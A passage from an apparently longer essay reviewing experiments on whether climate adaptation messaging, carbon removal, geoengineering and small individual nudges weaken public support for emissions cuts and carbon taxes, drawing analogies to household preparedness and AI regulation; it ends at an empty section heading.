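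Jarvis's answer deals reasonably well with McRae's objection, provided the help reaches the people who couldn't prepare. It doesn't address the complaint that the government is neglecting its own part. Britain lost its capacity to make antibiotics when the last domestic plant closed in 2025, according to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), and households can't restore that capacity by storing three days' food. The committee called the government apparently complacent and the country underprepared despite Be Ready.

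The committee also wanted every citizen to understand their responsibility to help prevent emergencies, so its members evidently saw no conflict between asking more of households and asking more of ministers. But it had begun its inquiry before the campaign started, and peers who study resilience professionally are unlikely to become complacent after reading a leaflet. Their report shows that the two demands can go together in one argument, but not that they go together in public opinion.

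### How these campaigns differ from the shelter drive

In 1961 the US government urged families to build shelters but left them to decide what to build, find a contractor and pay for the work. The shelters also had no other use. The Y2K and Swedish campaigns have asked households to store a few days' groceries, which they can eat later if nothing happens, while companies or taxpayers pay for the more expensive preparations. The moral argument has also changed. American clergy argued over whether a shelter owner could shoot a neighbour who tried to get in, whereas Swedish officials say that households with their own supplies leave more for their neighbours.

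The campaigns differ most in how much prevention people could see. Before 2000, Americans heard regular reports on the Y2K repairs, and most later credited them with preventing serious problems. Swedes can see conscripts training and the state planning its reserves, which may also help deter an attack by making the country harder to defeat. Britain has dozens of resilience committees, strategies and plans, but the Lords committee found that most of them are not connected to one another. British households are therefore more likely than Swedish ones to notice only the preparations they have been asked to make themselves, which is closer to the situation in 1961.

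This visible effort can't alone explain why there has been no obvious withdrawal in Sweden, because Swedes also trust their authorities and the supplies are cheap. But the Swedish example does suggest that household advice about AI should also show what the government itself is doing. The Lords committee cites a warning from the director of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI is "supercharging" risks from cyberattacks to biological weapons. Three days of food would help in a power cut caused by a cyberattack, but hardly at all in a biological attack. A government that gives this advice could describe in the same leaflet what it requires of AI developers and who checks that they comply. If it has nothing to describe, readers would be right to conclude that they are on their own.

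## Whether talk of climate adaptation weakens support for cutting emissions

Climate researchers have run the kind of experiment that is missing for fallout shelters and Y2K supplies. They randomly assigned people to hear about adaptation, such as raising roads above floodwater, then measured their support for cutting emissions. In most of these experiments, support stayed the same or rose slightly. Signs of weakened support come mainly from experiments in which adaptation and emissions cuts competed for the same money, and from some experiments on technologies that might counter warming itself.

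### Why campaigners avoided the subject

For years many environmentalists treated adaptation as nearly taboo because they feared that people who heard about sea walls would conclude that cutting emissions could wait. The Conversation's *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs* reports that some still worry about this, even as cities spend heavily on adaptation. Miami is spending an estimated $400–500 million on measures such as raising its flooded streets.

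Researchers often call this worry "moral hazard", after the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. In these experiments the term means much the same as risk compensation.

Avoiding talk of adaptation became harder to defend once some warming was unavoidable however fast emissions fell. Some campaigners now think such talk could recruit people to the climate movement. Young, Dablander and Aron (2026), for example, argue in *From moral motivations to material interests* that moral appeals have not built a large enough movement, and they want campaigners to organise around adaptation and people's immediate material interests.

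Many people don't separate adapting to climate change from cutting emissions. King's College London's *People want action on climate change adaptation and mitigation to improve lives* (2026) reports that most of the 7,000 people surveyed in Britain supported both equally, and that only half knew what "climate adaptation" means. Bouman, Emmerling and colleagues (2026), in *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies*, likewise found support for both in surveys of 27,910 people in nine European countries. People who see flood defences and wind farms as parts of the same effort have little reason to choose between them. But these surveys can't show whether hearing more about adaptation changes people's support for cutting emissions.

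### What happened when people read about adaptation

An early experiment by Evans and colleagues (2014) suggested that thinking about adaptation may make the risks of climate change more salient. *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) reports that participants who first answered questions about rising sea levels and how their community could adapt were more willing to reduce their own emissions than those who did not answer them.

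In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) gave people different versions of a news article, which described an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or make farms less vulnerable to drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher political priority than moderates who read the other versions, and were more supportive of subsidising the technology. A second experiment, about reducing demand for air conditioning in municipal buildings, did not reproduce the result.

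The evidence for salience here comes from one political group in one of two experiments. The subsidy is also a poor measure of support for cutting emissions, because readers who had just learned that the equipment helps in a drought might want it subsidised for that reason alone. The experiments are better evidence against compensation, since Carrico and colleagues found no sign in either that discussing adaptation reduced support for mitigation or concern about climate change.

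Later summaries have been less careful. Byfuglien and colleagues describe a rise in support among the public but don't mention the moderates or the second experiment. *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, which reports three experiments with 1,500 Chinese university students, makes the opposite mistake. It presents compensation as established and looks for ways to reduce it.

Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, asked 2,000 Americans to read a fictional newspaper article about a proposed gasoline tax. A control group read that failing to limit climate change could be catastrophic, while the other groups read about what adapting to it might cost. The cost information raised support for the tax slightly, and more specific information raised it further. Because the control group also read a warning, the mere mention of danger can't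 explain the difference.

However, the article told people that coping would be expensive, which is different from telling them that it would work. In the example above, preparation cut the person's loss to 700, which made the policy worth less than its cost of 40. If the person must also pay 200 to cope, but only if the disaster happens, they stand to lose 900. Halving the 10% risk is then worth 45, so they support the policy again.

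Much of the cost of climate adaptation depends on how severe climate change becomes. A city, for example, has to spend more on its streets if the sea rises further. A family, by contrast, pays for its emergency supplies before it knows whether anything will happen, so reminding it of the price gives it no extra reason to want the disaster prevented, unless prevention would make the supplies unnecessary.

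Urban and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments in four countries with about 4,800 people. In two of the five, people who had first considered adaptation had more favourable attitudes towards mitigation, and none of the five showed compensation. Considering mitigation first made no difference to attitudes towards adaptation. Two positive results out of five modestly support salience, but at least one experiment should probably have detected compensation if it were common.

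### A video for Norwegian farmers

Most of these messages concerned public policy or what communities could do. Byfuglien and colleagues came closer to a self-protection framing by telling farmers how to protect their own farms. In early 2023 they recruited 513 Norwegian farmers, mostly vegetable and potato growers. Some watched a 90-second video about cover crops, which grow alongside or after the main crop, protecting the soil and storing carbon.

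One version explained how cover crops could help limit climate change if many farmers planted them. The other explained how vulnerable farming is to climate change and how cover crops could make the viewer's own farm more resilient. A control group watched no video. The researchers then asked about an agreement between the government and farmers' unions to cut agricultural emissions and store more carbon in soil, and 369 farmers answered.

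| Measure | No video | Emissions video | Adaptation video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support before the video (1–7) | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Average support afterwards (1–7) | 4.47 | 4.80 | 4.92 |
| In favour afterwards (5 or higher) | 54% | 66% | 75% |
| Applied for a cover-crop subsidy that autumn | 15.4% | 16.8% | 15.6% |

Farmers who watched the adaptation video were 0.45 points (about 0.3 standard deviations) more supportive than those who watched no video. They were also more concerned about the local effects of climate change, as the salience hypothesis predicts. The difference between the two videos' effects was small enough to be due to chance.

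The adaptation video's effect was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the adaptation group was already about 0.3 points more supportive than the control group before anyone watched a video. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the main comparison doesn't adjust for it. Subtracting it leaves an effect of about 0.15 points for the adaptation video, compared with about 0.23 for the emissions video. This correction is rough, since the two questions named the agreement differently and some farmers answered only one of them. Even so, the figures show no sign that the adaptation video reduced support.

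The change came mostly from farmers who already leaned towards the policy. Strong opponents did not change their views, and neither video had a detectable effect on farmers who were initially less worried about climate change. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes practical advice will win over people who reject regulation.

The videos also made almost no difference to whether farmers applied for the cover-crop subsidy. About half said they intended to apply, but only 16% did. The experiment therefore tested the effect of hearing about protection rather than having it, and a farmer who had planted the crops and felt safer might have responded differently. Unlike storing bottled water, planting cover crops also helps to limit climate change, so even a farmer who planted them purely for self-protection would contribute to prevention.

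### Republicans and extreme weather

In the United States, adaptation might appeal to people who dislike emissions policy. *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) reports a December 2024 survey of 1,516 Republicans. Half answered questions about adapting to "extreme weather". The other half answered the same questions with the weather attributed to human-induced climate change. Everyone then answered identical questions about reducing climate change.

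Leaving out mention of climate change raised support for adaptation policies from 4.23 to 4.59 on a seven-point scale. Support for emissions policies was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.18 and 4.17, so making adaptation more popular neither weakened nor strengthened it. Because the adaptation questions always came first, everyone had been thinking about adaptation before they were asked about emissions. The survey therefore can't show whether raising the subject at all affected support for emissions policies.

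Bayes and colleagues suggest that adaptation suits conservative values such as self-reliance, and that prepping may make adaptation feel normal. Yet the same Republicans said they were less likely to take personal steps to adapt than to reduce emissions (2.73 against 2.97 on a five-point scale). This is probably for practical reasons, since the adaptation steps included buying sandbags and extra insurance, while the emissions steps included buying efficient light bulbs, which can save money.

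In *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation*, Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2026) added a second experiment that included Democrats. The Democrats favoured mitigation over adaptation, and the wording about extreme weather did not affect them in the same way. The researchers conclude that this wording could help build a coalition that includes Republicans, but could also draw attention away from the longer-term consequences that Democrats want to address.

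Adaptation could crowd out emissions cuts in a way that an opinion survey would not detect. Voters might support the cuts as strongly as before while politicians spend their time on flood defences that both parties accept. Similarly, a legislature could agree on stronger defences against cyberattacks without ever regulating the AI systems that make such attacks easier.

### When protection and prevention compete for money

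People in these surveys could support everything without giving anything up. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) made the choice harder by giving 2,182 Germans 10 euros each to divide between mitigation and adaptation in Germany. Participants first read about either short-term risks to Germany or long-term risks to the world.

In an experiment by Heckenhahn and colleagues, participants divided a fixed sum between adaptation and mitigation. Those who came to see a greater short-term risk to Germany gave a larger share to adaptation, while those who came to see a greater long-term risk to the world gave more to mitigation. Communicators often try to make climate change feel close to home, and the researchers warn that this may lead people to favour adaptation at the expense of mitigation. But the experiment exaggerates the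 conflict, because even participants who wanted more of both had to take from one to give to the other.

The clearest evidence that self-reliance crowds out cooperation comes from laboratory games. In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (2020), Gross, Veistola and colleagues gave groups a safety problem that members could solve together or alone. Cooperation declined when people could protect themselves. Those who depended less on the group often solved the problem individually, and inequality grew.

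Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, had 7,504 students play a similar game. Each group of four had two rich players with 120 units of money each and two poor players with 80 each. Over ten rounds they could pay towards private protection, which cost 60 units and covered one player, or shared protection, which cost 160 and covered all four. Anyone with neither at the end lost everything they had left.

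Shared protection was the better deal, since four equal payments of 40 would protect everyone, but it worked only if the others paid. If both rich players bought private protection and contributed nothing to the group, the two poor players would have to spend their combined 160 units on shared protection, leaving nothing to protect. They would do better to buy private protection too and keep 20 units each. The game reproduces Szasz's account, in which people who can afford a refuge leave the rest with fewer allies.

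Among the rich players, 62% bought private protection, compared with 32% of the poor. Rich players also put a smaller share of their money towards the shared protection (31%, compared with 40% for poor players). Even so, 1,151 of the 1,876 groups funded it. In about four fifths of those groups, at least one member had also bought private protection, so the group paid for some of its safety twice. Groups finished with an estimated average of 86 units in total, compared with 240 under perfect cooperation.

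Private protection evidently didn't make the public solution impossible. It is harder to say how much it reduced cooperation, because Malthouse and colleagues had no groups without the private option. The experiment by Gross and colleagues is better evidence on that point, though on a much smaller scale.

Several features of the games probably explain why they show crowding out when most surveys do not. In the 34-country game, private protection worked perfectly, and players could not also give the group the units they spent on it. Players also bought the protection instead of just reading about it. Backing up files meets none of these conditions well, because it protects people only partly and takes almost nothing away from a campaign for AI rules. A private bunker comes closer if its owner believes it will work and would otherwise have given the money to such a campaign.

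### Carbon removal and solar geoengineering

Some technologies might reduce warming or its effects without an immediate cut in emissions. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management, would reflect some sunlight away from the Earth. Both could reassure people more than a sea wall does, because they seem to protect everyone.

In an online experiment with 984 American adults, reading about carbon removal made some people see climate change as less of a threat, and people who saw less of a threat were less supportive of cutting emissions. This happened when participants read about carbon removal in general, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, or burning plant material for energy and capturing the emissions, but not when they read about reforestation. The pattern was stronger among conservatives than liberals.

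This indirect effect is weaker evidence than a fall in overall support would be. Reading about carbon removal can lower support by making the threat seem smaller while also raising it in some other way, and the experiment did find an offsetting rise in some cases. The evidence linking threat to support is also correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned the texts but not how threatened people felt.

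Research on solar geoengineering is just as mixed. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) review earlier experiments in which learning about the technology reduced support for mitigation, increased support for a carbon tax, or had no effect on willingness to pay taxes. They suspect differences in method explain some of the disagreement. For example, participants who know a study is about climate change may answer differently, and any text about climate change reminds people of the danger.

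Their own experiment dealt with both problems. They told 2,284 Americans that the study was about current topics, and gave everyone texts on abortion and gene editing, plus a third text on one of three topics: solar geoengineering, ordinary ways to cut emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to a climate charity or another charity.

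| Outcome | Racism text | Emissions text | Solar geoengineering text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to reduce own emissions (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

None of the differences met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The data also ruled out that reading about geoengineering changed the share of donors by 5 percentage points or more, the share who clicked on the petition by 6 percentage points or more, or support for the tax by 0.21 points or more.

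These limits are tight enough to rule out a dramatic loss of public support. They are weaker evidence against Hirschman's worry that a movement could lose its most committed members. Only about 15% of participants donated, so a fall of 5 percentage points would mean losing a third of the donors. The share who donated was slightly higher among those who read about geoengineering, so a loss that large is unlikely, but a much smaller one could still hurt a campaign.

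Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also describe a climate disaster game in which some participants played citizens and others played policymakers. The citizens did not neglect prevention when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers partly expected that they would. Leaders may therefore withhold useful information because they overestimate how easily it will make people complacent, as campaigners may have done with adaptation.

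The closest AI equivalent of carbon removal would be a promise that defensive AI systems will stop whatever attackers build. Such a promise suggests that experts will handle the danger, whereas advice to store water suggests that they might fail. The promise is therefore more likely to make rules on AI seem less urgent, if either message does.

### Advice that people can follow themselves

Few of these experiments told ordinary people how to protect themselves. One exception is a 2014 online experiment with 800 people in Britain. Everyone read a short passage about the storms, heatwaves and floods the country could expect. Each person then read about steps that either individuals or the government could take, either to adapt to climate change or to mitigate it.

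On average, support for mitigation policies didn't depend on which text people read. People who read advice on personal adaptation supported these policies about as much as those who read about the government cutting emissions. With roughly 400 people on each side of the main comparisons, the experiment could probably have detected a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, but not one much smaller.

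The effect varied with readers' prior concern about climate change. Less concerned readers supported mitigation policies more after reading about adaptation than after reading about mitigation, while the mitigation texts generally worked better with readers who were already concerned. This gives some support to the idea that practical advice can reach people who would ignore a call for regulation, but it fits poorly with the Norwegian experiment, in which the less concerned farmers did not respond. The two experiments also made different comparisons. The British participants all read about some response to climate change, so the mitigation text may simply have put off the less concerned readers more than the adaptation text did.

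Research on floods is closer to household preparedness. *Living With Floods Without Being Prepared* reports on residents of the Italian regions of Emilia-Romagna and Tuscany, which flooded in 2023. About 70% had never done anything to equip their homes for extreme weather. A video about flood risk made viewers see floods as more dangerous and act in more environmentally friendly ways. It also made them more likely to say they would vote for a coalition that prioritized fighting climate change. This supports risk salience, but the video gave information about the danger, and most viewers had made no preparations that might have made them feel safe.

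Experiencing a flood seems to have a similar effect, but only when the flood is very close. Xu's *Only in My Backyard* analysed ten years of donations by about 90,000 people in England, along with surveys that followed people over time. After a flood in their own postcode, people became more likely to give to environmental charities and support the Green Party. Floods that affected only close neighbours had no similar effect. This suggests that a leaflet asking people to imagine a flood may not have much effect either.

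A better test would give flood or wildfire advice to randomly chosen households, check months later who had prepared and felt safer, and then ask their views on emissions policy. No such experiments seem to exist, so although the climate evidence is fairly good on how people respond to hearing about protection, it is poor on how they respond once they have it.

The findings are harder to transfer to AI because many people already have settled views on climate change. In the British and Swiss surveys behind *Hand in Hand*, general environmental attitudes and scepticism about climate change explained between 37% and 54% of the variation in support for mitigation policies, more than perceptions of risk did. A short text about adaptation can do little to change such views. Newer opinions, such as those about AI rules, could shift more in either direction.

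The timing of the benefits also differs. Heckenhahn and colleagues point out that emissions cuts take decades to affect the climate, while adaptation can reduce damage soon. A carbon tax can't protect a family from a flood next winter, so it hardly competes with sandbags. Rules on AI models that help people carry out cyberattacks could reduce the danger within months, when a household's backups would also be useful. Backups and rules are therefore closer substitutes than sandbags and carbon taxes, and compensation could be stronger for AI-enabled cyberattacks than the climate experiments suggest.

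## Whether small individual measures weaken support for a carbon tax

The adaptation experiments mostly tested whether hearing about ways to cope with climate change reduces support for preventing it. Other researchers have tested whether one kind of prevention can reduce support for another. Governments and power companies encourage small steps, such as joining a renewable electricity plan, that cut emissions slightly at almost no cost. A carbon tax, which charges for the emissions people and companies cause, would achieve far more but is controversial. If offering people a small step makes them stop supporting the tax, the offer could do more harm than good.

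These small steps help prevent climate change but don't protect the person who takes them. A household that switches to a renewable plan is as exposed to the next heatwave as neighbours who didn't. Risk compensation therefore can't explain any loss of support for the tax. The loss would have to have another cause, perhaps that people think the problem is already being solved or feel they have done their share.

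### The case against individual measures

In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) compare society to a game. I-frame measures, such as showing households how their energy use compares with their neighbours', help the players do better under the existing rules. S-frame measures, such as a carbon tax or a green building code, change the rules. Chater and Loewenstein spent years designing i-frame measures and now think the emphasis on them was a mistake.

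Part of Chater and Loewenstein's complaint is that small individual measures achieve little. Many are nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. They cite an analysis of 126 trials by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, in which the average effect was 1.4%. The average effect reported in academic journals was 8.7%, largely because journals tend to publish successful trials.

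Their more serious charge is that i-frame measures draw attention and support away from s-frame reform. They argue that people find it hard to see a problem in two ways at once and treat responsibility as divisible, so blaming individuals more means blaming the system less. Taking one step against a danger may also reduce people's fear of it, and so their sense that more is needed. Most of this evidence comes from general psychology, and at least the claim about responsibility doesn't hold everywhere. After Sweden's 2018 preparedness brochure, people assigned more responsibility to citizens without assigning less to public bodies.

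Small measures could displace a carbon tax even if public opinion never changed, because officials have limited time and researchers have limited money. Chater and Loewenstein add that the demand for randomised trials favours small measures, because a researcher can send different letters to different taxpayers but can't give half of them a different tax system.

Chater and Loewenstein also argue that companies profit from the displacement. In the early 2000s the oil company BP promoted the personal "carbon footprint", and nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004. They find the same pattern in other industries. Food companies emphasise exercise and personal responsibility while lobbying against rules on food, and financial firms urge workers to save more under a pension system that suits the firms. Behavioural scientists unwittingly help by designing better calorie labels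 and savings reminders.

Chater and Loewenstein treat this corporate spending as indirect evidence that i-frame messages weaken support for reform. The spending does suggest that some executives expect this effect. But a company might also pay for a carbon calculator to improve its image, and executives can be wrong about what their advertising does.

### What the critics said

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies from dozens of other researchers. Cass Sunstein, co-author of the book *Nudge*, replied that he had never seen nudges displace larger reforms during his work in government. He thought that behavioural scientists' enthusiasm for nudges wouldn't make a list of 100 reasons why reform had stalled. In *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) respond that other senior policymakers had told them the opposite, but they agree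 that such displacement is not one of the main causes of slow progress on climate change.

Michael Hallsworth of the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as the British government's nudge unit, disputed Chater and Loewenstein's account of the history. They had quoted a talk in which David Cameron, the future prime minister, seemed to hope that comparing neighbours' energy bills could replace regulation. Hallsworth pointed to a government document from about six months later that described behavioural methods as complementing conventional policy. He also recalled using behavioural evidence to persuade British officials that exercise alone would not solve obesity.

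Hallsworth also found the distinction between the frames unclear. Chater and Loewenstein replied that a measure's frame depends on whom one is considering. A law against displaying cigarettes in shops only nudges smokers, who can still buy them, but it changes the rules for shopkeepers. Thaler objected that researchers can test only what officials allow, so the small effects of past nudges may be weak evidence of what behavioural science could do.

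Bright, Parry and Thoma, in *The Influence of Private Interests on Research in Behavioural Public Policy*, accept much of Chater and Loewenstein's diagnosis but describe private influence on research as a system-level problem. If so, Chater and Loewenstein's advice that behavioural scientists should choose better topics looks rather like an i-frame remedy.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Chater and Loewenstein accept that both kinds of measure are necessary, that nudges don't always crowd out larger policies, and that individual action very likely builds support for reform in some cases. Their remaining worry is about politicians who adopt a nudge hoping to avoid a harder decision.

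In a later research agenda, written with Connolly, they ask behavioural scientists to study how to design, introduce and explain s-frame policies, and how social movements win them. They want more comparisons between countries and periods, because researchers cannot randomly assign a carbon tax. In one laboratory market they cite, participants opposed a congestion charge at first but supported it after experiencing its benefits. Polls taken before a rule exists may therefore underestimate its eventual support, and this could also apply to rules on AI.

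### Six experiments with a green energy default

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) ran the most direct test of whether small measures displace public support for a carbon tax. They asked people to imagine they were policymakers considering a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a nudge that would require electricity companies to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out.

In Study 1A, 201 people read about a carbon tax and a nudge and rated each one. Half then chose between the tax and doing nothing, and 70% chose the tax. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Only 55% of them chose the tax, with or without the nudge, even though choosing the nudge did not require giving up the tax.

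The later studies varied this design. In Study 1B, half of the participants received a description of the tax that emphasised its cost. Study 2 tested whether an unrelated nudge, automatic enrolment in a workplace pension, had the same effect. In Studies 3A and 3B, participants made separate decisions on a nudge and a tax, and the order varied. These two studies also added a second pair of policies: a retirement savings default and higher taxes to expand Social Security, the US public pension.

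| Study | Participants | Support for the tax alone or asked first | Support with the nudge available or asked first | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: carbon tax | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 1B: carbon tax, cost not emphasised | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| 1B: carbon tax, cost emphasised | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
| 2: carbon tax with the green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
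| 2: carbon tax with the pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
| 3A: carbon tax | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 3A: Social Security tax | 401 | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 3B: carbon tax, policy school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 3B: Social Security tax, policy school alumni | 320 | 64% | 54% | No |
| 4: carbon tax | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

(Study 3A also let a third group decide on both policies together. Support for the two taxes in that group was 45% and 43%, about the same as when the nudge came first.)

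The pension nudge in Study 2 did not reduce support for the carbon tax, which suggests that the green energy nudge's effect was not due to a general dislike of adopting two policies at once. The crowding out also went only one way, since about 86% of participants in Study 3A supported the green energy nudge whether they considered it before or after the tax.

The alumni in Study 3B had attended a public policy school, and more than half had worked in a role that influenced policy. This expertise did not appear to prevent crowding out, which was statistically significant for both taxes among those with policy experience.

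Several of the results could individually be due to chance, including both direct comparisons in Study 1B. But support fell every time the nudge was related to the tax, and when the researchers combined the carbon tax results, they estimated an effect of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). The weaker results therefore more likely reflect a modest effect than no effect.

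The size of the drop in support is still uncertain. Study 2 repeated the version of Study 1B that emphasised the tax's cost, but support fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 in the original. Pooling the two gives a fall of about 13 points.

### Reading about a nudge and being able to choose it

Everyone in Studies 1A and 1B read about the green energy nudge, including those who could choose only the tax, so knowing about the nudge can't explain why the two groups differed. In Study 2, when the tax was the only option, 45% supported it after reading about the green energy nudge and 44% after reading about the pension nudge. Reading about the green energy nudge made a detectable difference only when people could choose it.

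Chater and Loewenstein describe these experiments as showing that merely alerting people to an i-frame measure, one aimed at individual behavior, reduces support for the tax. Study 2 supports a narrower claim, because support fell when the nudge was offered as an alternative to the tax. That situation is more like a politician choosing between two bills than a citizen reading a leaflet.

The design may also exaggerate how much people's opinions of the tax changed. Someone who wanted the government to act on climate change but disliked the tax had to choose it when the only alternative was doing nothing. When the nudge was available, they could choose it instead, as they would have preferred all along. Legislatures often have a cheaper option, though, so this kind of crowding out could still defeat a tax.

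### Telling people how little the nudge achieves

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suspected that the nudge offered false hope of solving the problem without much cost. Their participants generally thought it would cut emissions at least as effectively as the tax. In Study 4, they tested whether correcting this belief would raise support for the tax. When participants considered the nudge first, 60% supported the tax. When the researchers also told them that the nudge would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources, support rose to 72%. Pointing out that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised support to 73%.

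Learning how small the nudge's effect was barely reduced people's support for it. Their average rating of its effectiveness fell from 3.1 to 2.4 on a five-point scale, but 79% still supported it, compared with 82% of those who had not read the correction. It presumably remained popular because it requires so little of them.

The worked example above shows why the correction might work. Suppose the person believes that a cheap nudge would cut the risk of disaster by 30%, from 10% to 7%. The policy, which halves the remaining risk, is then worth 35, less than its cost of 40, so they stop supporting it. If they learn that the nudge would cut the risk by only 2%, to 9.8%, the policy is worth 49 and they support it again. They may have believed all along that the policy was more effective than the nudge. This fits the finding that even people who knew the tax was more effective were less willing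 to adopt it once the nudge was available.

The correction is promising, but the evidence for it comes from one online experiment with hypothetical decisions. The text about other sources of emissions may also have persuaded people by making a direct case for a broader policy. And nobody in the experiment was trying to oversell the nudge, as a company or minister might.

### Reminding people what they already do

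Other experiments drew attention to what people were already doing instead of offering a new measure. Werfel (2017) asked randomly chosen households in Japan to report their energy-saving actions on a checklist. These households supported a higher carbon tax less than those that didn't complete the checklist. Support fell especially sharply among people who reported many actions. Werfel attributed this to people seeing individual actions as more important relative to government regulation.

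Werfel varied only whether people reported the energy-saving steps they took at home, but Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* presents the weaker support for a carbon tax as an effect of taking them. Both groups had presumably been switching off their lights for years, so any effect of that on their politics had already occurred.

*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) describes a similar experiment in New Zealand, a survey of 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks (small rural properties). Some received information about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, this information reduced support for climate policy in farming but was less likely to reduce support for policies to protect native wildlife. As in Study 2, crowding out seems to have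 been stronger when the individual and national measures addressed the same problem.

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, tested when such reminders weaken support for a carbon tax. They thought a checklist might make the tax feel unfair, since people who already did a lot would now have to pay more too. People who connected the same actions to their values might instead see the tax as consistent with who they were. They also expected the checklist to weaken support less if the tax seemed to fall on industry.

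In their first study, they assigned participants in the eastern and midwestern United States to one of six groups and analyzed data from 3,182 of them. Some participants checked off which of 13 common energy-saving actions they took, others did the same and then wrote a sentence or two about how the actions related to their values, and a control group did neither. Everyone then read about a carbon tax of $50 a ton. Half read that it would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, and the rest read that polluting industries would have to pay.

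In two studies, Sparkman and colleagues found that the checklist reduced support only when the tax seemed to fall on individuals and people had not connected their actions to their values. When people made that connection, support rose, even for a tax that would cost them money. Werfel's result therefore seems to hold, but only under narrow conditions.

Surveys led by Karine Lacroix may explain why reminding people of their past actions often has little overall effect. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* reports that these reminders made Americans feel more strongly that they had already done enough, but also strengthened their environmental identity. People were no less willing to take collective action afterwards, perhaps because the two effects cancelled out, and they were more supportive of a carbon tax paid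 by companies. The surveys included 1,037, 2,461 and 2,437 people, so they should have detected a large loss of willingness.

There is less evidence about people who actually changed their behaviour. Carrico and colleagues (2018) found that people who ate less red meat for environmental reasons were as likely as others to donate to an environmental organisation, and became more concerned about climate change. Donating is a better sign of commitment than a survey answer, but it differs from supporting a tax that everyone must pay.

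*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) draws similar advice from this literature, including presenting small actions as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. People who see a low-energy light bulb as their contribution may feel finished, but seeing it as a first step gives them a reason to ask what comes next.

### Iran, Australia and the search for a general effect

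In *Costly Distractions* (2023), Hagmann, Liao and colleagues proposed a broader mechanism, in which individual and systemic measures compete for people's limited attention even when the measures are compatible in principle. In five experiments on climate, personal finance and health, just after seeing individual measures, people proposed more individual solutions of their own, held individuals more responsible and rated systemic measures as less effective. In their reply to critics, Chater and Loewenstein add that these participants were more likely to support charities that provide education than charities that lobby for reform.

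Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested this idea in two countries with very different politics. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated how effective ten climate measures would be. Depending on the group, eight, five or two of the ten measures were individual and the rest were systemic. The second experiment, with about 625 members of the Australian public, used a stronger contrast. One group rated eight individual measures, another rated eight systemic ones, and a control group took a science quiz.

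The mix made no statistically significant difference to support for government climate policies or to people's belief that society needed major changes. It also didn't change how much responsibility they assigned to the government. Support was fairly high in every sample, and people saw little conflict between individual and systemic measures.

In the second experiment, however, Australians who said they encountered more individual measures in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy. This is only a correlation, and the same people were less likely to think that individual measures could replace systemic ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if individual measures crowded out support for policy. The correlation may instead arise because people who notice energy-saving tips more often differ from those who notice government policies.

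Ghasemi and colleagues also found that people who thought individual action was effective tended to support climate policies more but assign less responsibility to the government. Crowding out could therefore look worse in surveys that measure only responsibility than in surveys that measure support.

Meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, are also inconclusive. Chater and Loewenstein cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Maki and colleagues, which found that encouraging one environmental behaviour raised people's intentions to do others but slightly reduced their support for policy. Zhao and Chen, two of their critics, cite two later analyses. The first, by Geiger and colleagues in 2021, found no consistent effect of one behaviour on others. The second, by Kumar and colleagues in 2023, found positive effects more often than negative ones.

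These results can be reconciled, because someone who recycles may also be willing to cycle to work yet oppose a higher fuel tax. Evidence about other behaviours therefore can't rule out a loss of support for policy. Maki and colleagues reported policy support separately and found a small negative effect on it.

Zhao and Chen use a charge for plastic bags as an example of individual action building support for reform. After England introduced the charge, people became more supportive of other charges to reduce plastic waste. But as Chater and Loewenstein point out, the charge was a rule that shops had to follow. The example is therefore better evidence that one modest regulation can prepare the public for another.

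### Why the experiments disagree

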